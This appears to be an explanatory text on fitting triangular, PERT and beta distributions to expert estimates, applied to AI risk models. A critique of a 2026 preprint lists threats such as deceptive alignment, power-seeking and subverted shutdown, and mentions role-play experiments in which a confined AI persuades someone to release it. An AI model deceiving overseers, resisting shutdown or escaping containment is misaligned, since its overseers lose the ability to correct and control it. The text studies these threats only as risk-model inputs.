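| 3 | 10.3% | 9.2% | 5.2 | 14% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 7.6% | 3.7 | 14% |

For x below m, the cumulative probability is ((m − a)/(b − a)) × ((x − a)/(m − a))^n, and for x above m it is 1 − ((b − m)/(b − a)) × ((b − x)/(b − m))^n. A simulation can therefore draw values as easily as from a triangular distribution, using an nth root instead of a square root.

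A modeller who has data can use it to estimate n. Van Dorp and Kotz do this with eight hypothetical task times known to lie between 2 and 12 hours. The best fit peaks at 5 hours and has n = 1.77, which makes it slightly flatter than a triangle. Without data, the expert has to supply one more number to set n.

The last column of the table shows that changing n leaves the probability below the peak the same as in the triangular distribution. This is a limitation, because an expert who gives 1%, 5% and 30% is still committed to an 86% chance that the true value is above their best guess. Some experts would accept that figure and others would be surprised by it. The PERT distribution gives 72% for the same three numbers, so the figure depends partly on the choice of distribution. Perepolkin and colleagues list a version of the two-sided power distribution that the modeller fits to quantiles,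 which lets the expert specify this probability directly.

### When three points are good enough

Three-point estimates are quick to collect, which matters when a project has hundreds of tasks and little time for each interview. For ordinary tasks, the choice of curve may matter less than errors in the estimates themselves. If an engineer says that a task will take at least 8 days, most likely 10 and at most 15, the PERT mean is 10.5 days and the triangular mean is 11, a difference of 5%. If the maximum should have been 20 days, correcting it raises the PERT mean by 8% and the triangular mean by 15%.

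Roos and den Hertog (2021), in *A distributionally robust analysis of the program evaluation and review technique*, give the strongest evidence that the choice of curve can matter little. They fixed each task's limits, mean and average distance from the mean, then calculated the longest expected project duration that any curves meeting those conditions could produce. Their 480 test projects had 30 tasks each, and a task could take from 5% less to 15% more than its mean. On average, the worst case was less than 1% longer than PERT's answer, and it was never as much as 3% longer. When the limits were widened to 15% below and 45% above the mean, the gap grew roughly in proportion to the width of the range.

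However, the result takes the mean as given, and the triangular and PERT distributions differ in their means. It also concerns only the expected duration, so it doesn't show how likely a very long delay is. Like PERT, it assumes independent tasks.

*Simplified Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT)* drops the optimistic time and fits a normal distribution to the most likely and pessimistic times. This produced results similar to conventional PERT on 12 project networks. However, the method's errors exceed 10% when a task's skewness is above 0.28 or below −0.48. (Skewness is a standard measure of lopsidedness, and is zero for a symmetrical curve.) The attack step is above the upper limit, with a skewness of 0.52 with a triangular distribution and 0.73 with a PERT distribution.

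### From task times to probabilities

This defence is weaker for the attack step, whose range is two to four times its mean, whereas the ranges in Roos and den Hertog's narrower test were a fifth of the mean. Switching the attack step from PERT to triangular raises its average by 41%, about as much as moving the maximum from 30% to 45% within the triangular distribution. Part of their result still applies, in that two curves with the same mean give the same average for a chain of independent steps. A modeller who wants only that average should use the interview to estimate the mean and not worry about the shape.

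Keefer and Bodily tested distributions between 0 and 1, so their results apply directly to probabilities. The problem with spread also applies to probabilities. If the expert's 1% and 30% are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal curve, its coefficient of variation is about 1.4, far higher than a triangular or PERT distribution can reach with any three non-negative numbers.

The lognormal shape carries over less well to probabilities, because a task can always take longer but a probability cannot exceed 1. There is also little reason to expect the same optimism. An engineer may give a short estimate to win approval for a project, while a security expert estimating an attacker's chances has different incentives and could err in either direction.

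Calibration is also much harder. A finished task has a duration to compare with the estimate, but an attempted attack only succeeds or fails, and its probability of success can't be determined from that one outcome. Distinguishing a true success rate of 8.5% from one of 12% with reasonable confidence would require records of about 300 comparable attempts. Without them, the modeller can at least show the expert the mean and median of the chosen curve and ask whether they look right.

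## Why are the tails thin, and what does that do to a risk estimate?

An expert who checks the mean and median of a curve checks only its middle, but people who set safety rules often care more about the upper tail, the chance that a probability is much higher than the best guess. The triangular and PERT distributions put little probability there when the most likely value is well below the maximum, because both curves fall to zero at the maximum.

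### How fast the probability runs out

The upper tail of a triangular distribution is itself a small triangle. Take a point at a distance ε below the maximum b, but still above the most likely value m. The density there is 2ε/((b − a)(b − m)), and the area beyond it is half the base times the height:

P(X > b − ε) = ε²/((b − a)(b − m))

For the attack step, with a = 1%, m = 5% and b = 30%, the denominator is 29 × 25, or 725. A value of 25% is 5 points below the maximum, so ε is 5 and the chance of exceeding it is 25/725, or 3.4%. Because ε is squared, halving it divides that chance by four.

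Close to b, only the factor (b − x)^(β−1) in the PERT density changes much. The density therefore shrinks like ε^(β−1), and the area beyond the point like ε^β:

P(X > b − ε) ≈ (ε/(b − a))^β / (β B(α, β))

The beta function, B(α, β), is the constant that makes the total area under the density curve 1. For the attack step, β is 4.45 and B is 0.080. Halving the distance to the maximum now divides the remaining probability by about 22. The approximation gives a 0.11% chance of exceeding 25%, and the exact figure is 0.10%.

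| Chance that the attack step exceeds | Triangular | PERT |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 3.4% | 0.10% |
| 29% | 0.14% | 0.00009% |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |

At 25%, the triangular and PERT curves differ by a factor of 33, even though both use the same three numbers from the expert. Suppose a company pays for extra protection whenever it estimates more than a 1% chance that an attacker's success rate at this step exceeds 25%. It would pay if its modeller used a triangular distribution but not if the modeller used PERT.

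The 95th percentile is 24.0% for the triangular curve and 17.6% for PERT. An expert who said "at most 30%" might be surprised that PERT gives only a one-in-twenty chance of anything above 17.6%.

PERT's upper tail is thinnest for lopsided estimates of this kind, because β equals 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a) and approaches its largest value, 5, as the most likely value approaches the minimum. Estimates for unlikely events often have a low best guess and a maximum far above it. Reducing PERT's weight on the most likely value from 4 to 2 lowers β to 2.72 and raises the chance of exceeding 25% to 1.2%, but it also raises the mean. According to Hahn and López Martín (*Robust project management with the tilted beta distribution*, 2015), the beta distribution offers little room to make extreme values more likely while keeping the single peak that modellers usually want.

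### A 2026 estimate of the risk of losing control of AI

A preprint posted in June 2026 shows how these tails behave inside a larger model, which estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a *bowtie* diagram, which has the causes of an accident on the left, the accident in the middle and the consequences on the right. The model has six causes, called threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. It gives each threat a probability of arising and each barrier a probability of failing.

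The first threat is an AI system that repeatedly improves itself, and the most likely value for its probability is 15%. The three barriers against it are containment, limits on computing power and techniques for aligning AI systems with human intentions, which fail with probabilities of 60%, 40% and 45%. Multiplying the four numbers gives 1.6%. The total is the sum of six such results, one for each threat.

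Each input also has a low and a high value. The table shows the result when all the published inputs are at their low, most likely or high values.

| Threat | All low | All most likely | All high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.53% | 1.62% | 3.85% |
| Power-seeking | 0.65% | 1.98% | 4.88% |
| Deceptive alignment (the AI only appears to share its developers' goals) | 1.05% | 2.70% | 6.93% |
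| Locked-in values that people can no longer correct | 0.50% | 1.49% | 3.86% |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.83% | 2.18% | 5.25% |
| Malicious misuse | 0.79% | 2.48% | 5.36% |
| Total | 4.3% | 12.4% | 30.1% |

(Adding the results assumes that the threats never overlap. If they were independent instead, the middle total would be 11.8%, so this assumption makes little difference.)

A Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs drew each of the 23 inputs independently from a triangular distribution. The median total was 12.8%, and 90% of the runs fell between 11.3% and 14.4%. That interval is 3.1 percentage points wide, while the full range of possible totals spans almost 26 points.

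In a sensitivity test, the preprint also kept every barrier at its base value and varied the six threat probabilities together. Setting them to their low values lowered the total to 8.2%, and setting them to their high values raised it to 17.9%. Both results lie well outside the 90% interval, even though the authors considered every value used possible.

The paper contrasts its interval with expert opinion, citing a range of 10 to 80% from a survey by Gladstone AI, a company that assessed AI risks for the US State Department, and medians of 5 to 14% from other surveys. It attributes the interval's narrowness to the barriers and the triangular distributions, and interprets it as a sign of consistency and of "robustness in the model's outputs under the given assumptions". It also acknowledges that treating the barriers as independent could lead it to underestimate failures that happen together.

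The expert ranges reflect disagreement among people who were answering somewhat different questions, and the Gladstone range concerns superintelligent systems in particular, so they are not 90% intervals for the same quantity. Even so, a three-point interval is remarkably narrow when experts differ by 70 points.

### Why the interval is so narrow

Most of the narrowing occurs because high and low draws cancel out, as in the total of many independent task times. The National Academy of Construction's *An Overview of Correlation* gives the general rule that, without correlation, the distribution of total cost narrows in proportion to 1/√n as the number of cost items, n, grows.

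The preprint's model follows this rule closely. For each of the six threats, the probability of getting past all the barriers has a standard deviation of about 21% of its mean. Dividing by √6 gives about 9%, which matches the total's standard deviation of 9% of its mean, or 1.1 percentage points. Within each threat, a low draw for one barrier also often offsets a high draw for another.

Recalculating the interval from the published inputs under different assumptions can separate this effect from that of the thin tails. The figures below are calculated from the mean, variance and skewness of the total, so the last digit is approximate.

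| Treatment of the inputs | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|
| Triangular, independent | 11.1% to 14.8% |
| PERT, independent | 11.0% to 14.4% |
| Flat between the same limits, independent | 10.5% to 15.9% |
| Triangular, all rising and falling together | 6.4% to 23.5% |

The first row uses the paper's assumptions, but its interval is slightly wider than the published one. The difference is larger than chance would normally produce in 1,000 runs.

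Replacing the triangular distributions with flat ones, which have no thin tails, only widens the interval from 3.7 to 5.4 points. In the last row, every input keeps its triangular distribution, but each run sets all the inputs to the same percentile, which widens the interval to 17 points. In this model, whether the inputs are independent therefore affects the interval's width much more than the shape of their distributions does.

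The two effects reinforce each other at the extremes. A symmetrical triangular input has a 2% chance of landing in the top tenth of its range. The chance that all 23 independent inputs land there in the same run is less than 1 in 10^38, so no simulation will come near the 30.1% total. Even a total above 20% would occur in fewer than one run in a million.

If 23 quantities were estimated from separate evidence, their errors would tend to cancel, and the total would be more reliable than any single estimate. But the preprint's inputs share much of their evidence. For example, its notes cite Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI in support of five of the six threat probabilities. If that report is too optimistic, all five could be too low.

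The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this problem the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. When analysts estimate the failure rates of several similar components from the same data, an error in the data affects all of them in the same direction. The NRC's guidance for reactor risk assessments therefore asks analysts to include the correlation or justify leaving it out. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* similarly warns that ignoring correlation will probably understate the spread and create "a false sense of confidence in the estimate".

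### Reading the limits as percentiles

A modeller can widen the tails by treating the expert's low and high values as percentiles and solving for limits further out. If 1% and 30% are the 5th and 95th percentiles for the attack step, the triangle runs from −3.1% to 38.3%, as before. The chance of exceeding 25% rises from 3.4% to about 13%, but the modeller has to deal with the negative values.

A PERT distribution can avoid negative values by starting at zero, the logical limit. With the peak still at 5%, its maximum must be about 56% for 5% of its probability to lie above 30%. About 3% then lies below 1%, so the lower percentile no longer matches exactly. The PERT maximum must move much further than the triangular one because so little of the PERT distribution's probability lies near its upper end. The mean rises from 8.5% to 12.7%.

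The *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook*, the US government source behind ICEAA's slides, goes further by using the 15th and 85th percentiles. It cites evidence that experts' ranges never covered more than 70% of the uncertainty. For lopsided estimates, it divides the missing 30% unevenly so that the wider curve has the same share of its area on each side of the peak as the original.

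For a triangular distribution, this means multiplying each limit's distance from the most likely value by 1/(1 − √q), where q is the probability outside the stated range. With q = 0.3, the multiplier is 2.21. The attack step's lower limit moves from 4 to 8.8 points below the most likely value, and its upper limit moves from 25 to 55.3 points above it. The new triangle runs from −3.8% to 60.3%, and the chance of exceeding 30% rises from zero to 26%.

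The handbook gives this rule for costs and recommends showing the expert the widened range to check that it looks reasonable. This is useful here because an expert who gave 30% as the highest value may well object to a curve that reaches 60%.

In the preprint, the most likely failure probability for containment is 60%, with limits of 50% and 70%. Treating those limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles moves the ends of the distribution to about 45% and 75%. Doing the same for all 23 inputs widens the 90% interval for the total to 10.3% to 15.9%, if the draws remain independent. If all the inputs moved together, each would be at its stated low value in the 5th-percentile run and its stated high value in the 95th-percentile run, so the interval would be the range in the earlier table, 4.3% to 30.1%.

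### Adding a flat component

A modeller who trusts the expert's limits can still put more probability near them. Hahn (2008), in *Mixture densities for project management activity times*, proposed the *beta-rectangular distribution*, which mixes a beta curve with a flat one over the same interval. Its density is

θ × (beta density) + (1 − θ)/(b − a)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the share given to the beta curve. To draw a value, the computer uses the beta curve with probability θ and otherwise picks any value in the interval with equal chance.

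Suppose the modeller gives the attack step's PERT curve a share of 80% and a flat distribution the other 20%. The flat part has a 5/29 chance of exceeding 25%, so the mixture's chance is 0.8 × 0.10% + 0.2 × 17.2% = 3.5%. This is 34 times the chance under PERT alone and almost the same as under the triangular distribution. Near the maximum, the tail now shrinks in proportion to ε itself, so the chance of exceeding 29% is 0.7% instead of about one in a million.

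The flat part also raises the mean from 8.5% to 9.9% and the standard deviation from 4.8 to 6.3 points. Values above 30% remain impossible, so mixing does not help if the expert's maximum is wrong.

López Martín, Garcia Garcia and colleagues (2012), in *An alternative for robust estimation in Project Management*, object that the mixture has no simple formula for its cumulative probability and that its parameters are hard to interpret. The first objection matters little in a simulation, which can draw from the two parts separately. The second is more serious, because an expert has no obvious way to choose between a θ of 0.8 and one of 0.9. One could describe 1 − θ as the chance that the expert's most likely value is worthless and only the limits are right, but few experts will have thought of their estimate that way.

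A flat component adds equal weight at both ends, although a risk analyst may be worried about only one. Hahn and López Martín replace it with a sloping line to create the *tilted beta distribution*. They designed it for projects whose managers tend to be optimistic, so that an independent risk manager could give more weight to long delays. If the line for the attack step rises from zero at 1% to its highest point at 30%, again with a 20% share, the chance of exceeding 25% becomes 6.4% and the mean becomes 10.9%. The expert's three numbers don't determine the slope, and whoever chooses it has considerable influence over the result.

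Neither mixture would widen the interval for the preprint's total much. Giving every input a flat distribution produced an interval of 10.5% to 15.9%, which is about as wide as the beta-rectangular distribution could make it while the draws remained independent.

### Drawing a shared barrier once

The preprint lists 17 barriers against the six threats, but only 11 are distinct. Techniques for aligning AI systems and limits on computing power each appear under three threats, and international governance and monitoring of AI systems each appear under two. Each repeated barrier has the same range wherever it appears, but the simulation draws a new value for every appearance. In a single run, alignment techniques could fail 36% of the time against one threat and 54% against another.

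Some of this variation is plausible, since a technique may work better against one threat than another. But much of the uncertainty is about how well the technique works in general, and that part should stay the same throughout a run. The simplest correction is to draw one value for each shared barrier per run and use it everywhere the barrier appears.

Raising the failure probability of alignment techniques from 45% to 55% under all three threats adds 1.4 points to the total. A single draw lands in the top tenth of its range in 2% of runs, but three independent draws all do so in only 8 runs in a million.

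Drawing each of the four shared barriers once widens the 90% interval from 11.1–14.8% to about 10.7–15.2%. The mean stays at 12.9% because no barrier appears twice under the same threat. The NRC warns that the mean also comes out too low when a calculation multiplies correlated failures together. In the paper's sensitivity test, all three entries for alignment techniques already move up or down together, so this change would make the simulation consistent with that test.

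Combining this correction with the percentile reading gives an interval of about 9.8% to 16.5%, roughly twice as wide as the published interval but still much narrower than the range of expert opinion the authors cite. The remaining correlation between different barriers could widen it further, but no simulation can exceed 30.1% with the stated limits.

Those limits are largely the authors' own judgments. Every barrier's range extends 10 points either side of its most likely value, whether the barrier is an international treaty or a hardware switch. For 11 of the 17 entries, the authors acknowledge in the notes that no source states the range directly and explain what they inferred it from. For containment, they relied partly on accounts of role-playing experiments in which one person, playing a confined AI, tried to persuade another to release it. Moving all the barriers together between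 their limits, with the threats at their most likely values, changes the total from 6.6% to 20.8%. If every barrier failed completely, the total would be 89%.

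## How does a beta distribution express uncertainty about a probability?

A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so a modeller can use a beta distribution over that range without having to estimate a maximum. PERT instead stretches a beta distribution between limits chosen by an expert. On the range from 0 to 1, the two parameters are easier to interpret, as a record of successes and failures.

The density at a probability p is

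p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

The modeller chooses the positive numbers α and β, and B(α, β) is again the beta function. The mean is μ = α/(α + β), and the variance is αβ/((α + β)²(α + β + 1)) = μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1). The ratio of α to β therefore sets the mean, and for a given mean, a larger α + β makes the curve narrower. Beta(2, 18) and Beta(20, 180) both have a mean of 10%, but their standard deviations are 6.5 and 2.1 percentage points.

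### Successes and failures

Suppose attackers try the same step many times under the same conditions, and each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability p. The chance of a particular record with s successes and f failures is p^s × (1 − p)^f. Bayes' rule tells the modeller to multiply this by the density they held before seeing the record, called the prior, and rescale the result so that its area is 1. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the new density is also a beta:

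Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + s, β + f)

Updating a beta distribution on yes-or-no data means adding the number of successes to α and the number of failures to β. Statisticians call the beta a *conjugate prior* for such data because the updated distribution is also a beta. Updating a PERT distribution that ends at 30% can't give any probability to higher values, even after a hundred successes in a row.

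The two parameters also determine the shape of the curve.

| Parameters | Shape | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Both equal to 1 | Flat (uniform) | The modeller has no data and treats every probability as equally likely |
| Both above 1 | One hump | Some attempts have succeeded and others failed, or an expert's best guess lies between 0 and 1 |
| One above 1, the other 1 or less | J-shaped, highest at one end | Every attempt so far has failed, or every attempt has succeeded |
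| Both below 1 | U-shaped, highest at both ends | The step nearly always works or nearly always fails, and the modeller doesn't know which |

Twenty failures in a row turn the flat distribution into Beta(1, 21), whose density is highest at zero. Its mean is 4.5% and its 95th percentile is 13%, so a short run of failures is weak evidence that a step is impossible. The U-shaped Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts 20% of its probability below 10% and another 20% above 90%. One success and one failure turn it into Beta(1.5, 1.5), which peaks at 50%, because a step that nearly always works or nearly always fails would seldom produce one of each in two attempts.

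### Choosing α and β

A modeller who has records of comparable attempts can start from the flat distribution and add the counts of successes and failures to its two parameters. Three successes in 40 attempts give Beta(4, 38). The mean is 9.5%, and 90% of the probability lies between 3.4% and 17.8%.

If there are no records, the modeller can ask an expert for a mean and for the number of observed attempts that would carry as much weight as the expert's judgment. If the mean is μ and this *equivalent sample size* is n, then α = μn and β = (1 − μ)n. A mean of 10% with the weight of 20 attempts gives Beta(2, 18). If three of the next ten attempts succeed, the distribution becomes Beta(5, 25), and the mean rises to 16.7%. Had the expert claimed the weight of 200 attempts, the mean would rise only to 11.0%. Few people have practice in stating an equivalent sample size, but they can consider whether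 updates like these seem reasonable.

The third method fits the curve numerically to a most likely value and two percentiles. When α and β are both above 1, the curve peaks at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2). A computer tries different values of α and β and keeps the pair that comes closest to the expert's answers. For the attack step, the target peak is 5%. If the expert is 90% confident that the probability lies between 1% and 30%, the target 5th percentile is 1% and the target 95th percentile is 30%.

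Two parameters generally cannot meet three conditions, so something has to give:

| Conditions met exactly | α | β | Peak | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak and 95th percentile | 1.52 | 10.79 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 30% | 12.3% |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 1.21 | 9.41 | 2.4% | 1.0% | 30% | 11.4% |

A beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that peaks at 5% cannot have a 5th percentile below about 1.6%, so no distribution in this family matches both the expert's best guess and lower limit. Minimising the total squared error, in percentage points, gives a distribution close to the one in the first row. This fit misses the lower limit only slightly, and its mean is near the triangular distribution's 12.0%. But its upper tail is much heavier, with about a 10% chance of exceeding 25%, compared with 3.4% for the triangular distribution and 0.1% for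 PERT when both end at 30%.

The first row's α and β add up to 12.3, so the expert's opinion counts for about as much as a dozen attempts. Adding records of 6 successes in 30 attempts would raise the mean from 12.3% to 17.8%.

The mean depends a good deal on the expert's stated confidence. If it were 70% instead of 90%, the limits would become the 15th and 85th percentiles. A beta distribution with its peak still at 5%, fitted to the upper limit, would then have a mean of about 17%.

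### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

In December 2025, a team led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a large application of this kind of fitting. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. Each model calculates an expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

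The team first estimated each input for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. Ideally, it would have estimated the probabilities from counts of successful and failed attacks. But attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, so the team lacked the failure counts it would have added to β. It therefore combined incident statistics with case studies and asked a cybersecurity expert to review each model.

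To test the reviewing, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model and rewrote the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three, but this is modest evidence because they had warned him that some values might be false. When they raised the most likely value for one probability from 70% to 90%, he commented only that the estimates "feel a little high, too".

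The team next had to estimate how AI would change the inputs. They described an AI model's capability using two sets of test problems, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts to suppose that a given problem was the hardest one a model could reliably solve, then estimate each input for attackers with full access to that model. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, had ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates.

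The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess and a plausible range, and stated how confident they were in that range, from 50% to 100%. They discussed their reasons in a workshop run by forecasters with strong track records, then estimated again on their own. The procedure follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), whose designers let experts choose their own level of confidence because they believe this reduces overconfidence.

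The nine people estimated values only for the small-company ransomware model. For the other eight models, the team instructed the AI Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked all the AI's values for plausibility.

### From answers to distributions

Murray and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to each expert's estimate of each probability. They chose the beta because it is limited to values from 0 to 1, is the conjugate prior for yes-or-no events, and can be strongly skewed in either direction. They considered gamma and lognormal distributions for costs but wanted to use one family throughout.

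The number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage in dollars have no natural upper limit. For these, the team used PERT distributions but fitted the minimum and maximum to each expert's estimates, requiring only that the minimum be above zero. If an expert's best guess is 50 attackers and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 10 and 300, the fitted curve runs from near zero to about 560. This avoids treating the "highest plausible" value as an absolute limit, but the maximum of 560 comes from the fitting, and no expert has judged it.

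The team asked for the most likely value because research suggests that people tend to report it anyway and find it easier to give than other central values. The median did better in Keefer and Bodily's tests, but they assumed that experts make no errors, so the two findings are compatible. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which estimates how well security controls work, instead fits each beta to an expert's median and 90th percentile. Because a beta distribution has two parameters, it can match both answers exactly.

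### Drawing from one expert at a time

When there are several experts, the modeller has a distribution from each of them for every input. At the start of each run, SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws every input from that expert's distributions. Over many runs, each input follows a *mixture*, whose density is the average of the experts' densities.

Suppose one expert's belief about a step is Beta(2, 18), with a mean of 10%, and another's is Beta(6, 14), with a mean of 30%. Averaging the parameters gives Beta(4, 16), which has a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 8.7 points. An equal-weight mixture of the two original distributions has the same mean but a standard deviation of 13.1 points, because it includes both the disagreement between the experts and each expert's own uncertainty. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* also uses a mixture for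 this reason, but gives more weight to experts who rate their own expertise highly.

Using the same expert for a whole run preserves the correlation between inputs, which a separate mixture for each input would lose. Suppose the two experts hold these beliefs about all four steps of an attack. If each run uses one expert, the average chance of completing all four is the average of 0.1⁴ and 0.3⁴, or 0.41%. If the simulation picks an expert afresh for every step, the average is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The correlation arises because an expert who thinks attackers are skilled will probably give high figures for every step.

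*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead aims to combine expert opinion into a single distribution for each uncertain quantity. This is simpler to update and explain, but the pattern is lost if the model then draws the quantities separately.

SaferAI's method captures only the correlation from differences between experts. Within a run, the draws for different steps are still independent, even though an expert who overestimates attackers at one step probably overestimates them at others. Murray and colleagues also left out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people.

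### What the experts disagreed about

The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that both findings may be due to the fact that a probability can't exceed 1, which leaves less room to disagree.

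Two experts who estimate a step's probability at 1% and 5% are only four percentage points apart, but their estimates of the yearly damage differ by a factor of five. Panels can also differ by many percentage points. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of experts estimated the probability that attackers with AI help could develop a piece of malware, and the groups differed by an average of 16.6 points.

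The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. So different experts probably mean different things by 90% confidence, although the fitting treats them all the same.

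For the ransomware model, the team could compare the simulated experts with human ones. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated estimate.

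The simulated experts also reported less uncertainty than people, especially about highly capable AI, and differed less from one another. As the hypothetical AI improved, the upper tail grew heavier in the human estimates of total risk but not in the simulated ones. A heavier tail is reasonable when people are judging systems nobody has seen.

This affects the averages as well as the ranges. The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two. Murray and colleagues trace the reductions partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The other cause is that the simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which lowers the mean. For example, the fitted mean for the attack step is 12.3%. If a simulated expert raised the best guess from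 5% to 6% but gave a range of about 3.5% to 10%, the mean would fall below 7%, and AI would appear to have nearly halved the attacker's chances even though the best guess had gone up.

Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. One reason is that the experts estimated averages, such as the mean damage per attack, so the distributions show uncertainty about those averages, not how bad a single attack could be. If a few enormous losses account for much of the total, experts may leave them out when they judge the mean. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate the risk in such cases and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

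### Follow-up work in 2026

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware exercise with two other AI models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI study.) The simulated panels again came close to the human medians on probabilities but diverged on the numbers of attackers and attempts. For the more capable hypothetical systems, Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases in these numbers than people did, so AI estimators do not always underestimate quantities.

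One disagreement came from the wording of the question. The instructions gave both the share of victims who pay a ransom, 30%, and the average payment, $550,000. The question was only about the payment, but most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two numbers. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level. Readers can find this kind of error in the experts' written reasons but not in a fitted distribution.

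They also tested the ranges on questions with known answers, asking simulated experts to predict how often AI agents had succeeded on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. The average predictions were accurate, but the ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the set. A modeller who treated these as 90% ranges would fit beta distributions that were too narrow.

Giving the AI different personas did little to correct this. After the simulated experts had seen a summary of each other's views, personas running on the same AI model differed by only 0.5 percentage points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round of estimates and from the disagreement between AI models. SaferAI's eight simulated scenarios all relied on one AI model, so only the first-round estimates are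 available for them.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of its authors, including Murray, work at SaferAI. The paper calls the assumption of independent inputs "rarely justified", because an AI model that helps with one step of an attack is likely to help with others. But ten inputs have 45 pairwise correlations, and estimating those could add more uncertainty than it removes. The paper also warns of circularity when AI models help to estimate the risks of AI, particularly if future models can recognise that they are being evaluated.

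Checking any of these distributions against real events is harder still. Even in cybersecurity, sources disagree widely about the damage from past attacks, and biology has fewer records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which proposes using SaferAI's approach for biological risks, notes that experts on those risks would have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as whether the result changes much when one input varies and whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same with a different set of experts, but a model can pass both and still be wrong about the size of the risk.

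## Why use log-odds for probabilities near zero or one?

Percentage points are a poor unit for rare events. Two experts who put an attacker's chance of success at 0.1% and 1% are less than one point apart, but over 10,000 attempts one expects 10 break-ins and the other 100. The same problem occurs near 100%. A filter that blocks 99% of malicious emails lets through ten times as many as one that blocks 99.9%, although their rates also differ by less than one point.

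Log-odds are symmetric around a probability of 50%. Raising a probability from 0.1% to 1% increases its log-odds by 2.31, from −6.91 to −4.60, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases them by the same amount, from 4.60 to 6.91.

Some frequencies are hard to compare on a linear scale. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* notes that the relative frequencies of causes of death span six orders of magnitude, so most of the rare ones would be indistinguishable from zero on a percentage chart. People also intuitively stretch the ends of the probability scale to some extent. According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of how number sense affects probability judgments, people find the difference between 0.99 and 1 larger than the one between 0.50 and 0.51.

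### Adding up evidence

Log-odds also simplify Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Taking logarithms turns multiplying the odds by this ratio into addition, so each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

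Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that an intruder is inside its network. Its detector raises an alarm on 90% of days when an intruder is present and on 5% of other days. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 90/5, or 18, and ln 18 is 2.89.

| Days with an alarm | Log-odds | Probability of an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1% |
| 1 | −1.70 | 15% |
| 2 | 1.19 | 77% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 98% |

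Every alarm adds 2.89 to the log-odds, although the first raises the probability by 14 points, the second by 61 and the third by 22. A day without an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 10/95 and subtracts 2.25. We can add these amounts only if the alarms are independent once we know whether there is an intruder. If a harmless backup program sets off the detector every morning, three alarms provide little more evidence than one.

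Small increases in a probability near one can require strong evidence. Moving from 99% to 99.9% takes a likelihood ratio of about 10, which is enough to move someone from 50% to about 91%.

### Layers of defence against extinction

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) divides humanity's protection into three layers: preventing catastrophes, responding before they become global, and surviving the ones that do. A catastrophe causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so the probability of extinction is the product of three conditional probabilities. In the blog post *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes asks whether log-odds are a natural scale for this model.

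When a small probability is the product of several others, its log-odds are close to the sum of their logarithms. The log-odds of p are ln p − ln(1 − p). The second term is close to zero when p is small, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For example, if a disaster must get through three layers of defence to cause extinction, and has a 10% chance of getting through the first, 20% for the second and 5% for the third, the probability of extinction is 0.1%. The three logarithms add up to −6.908, and the log-odds of 0.1% are −6.907. Halving the probability for any layer subtracts about 0.69 from the log-odds.

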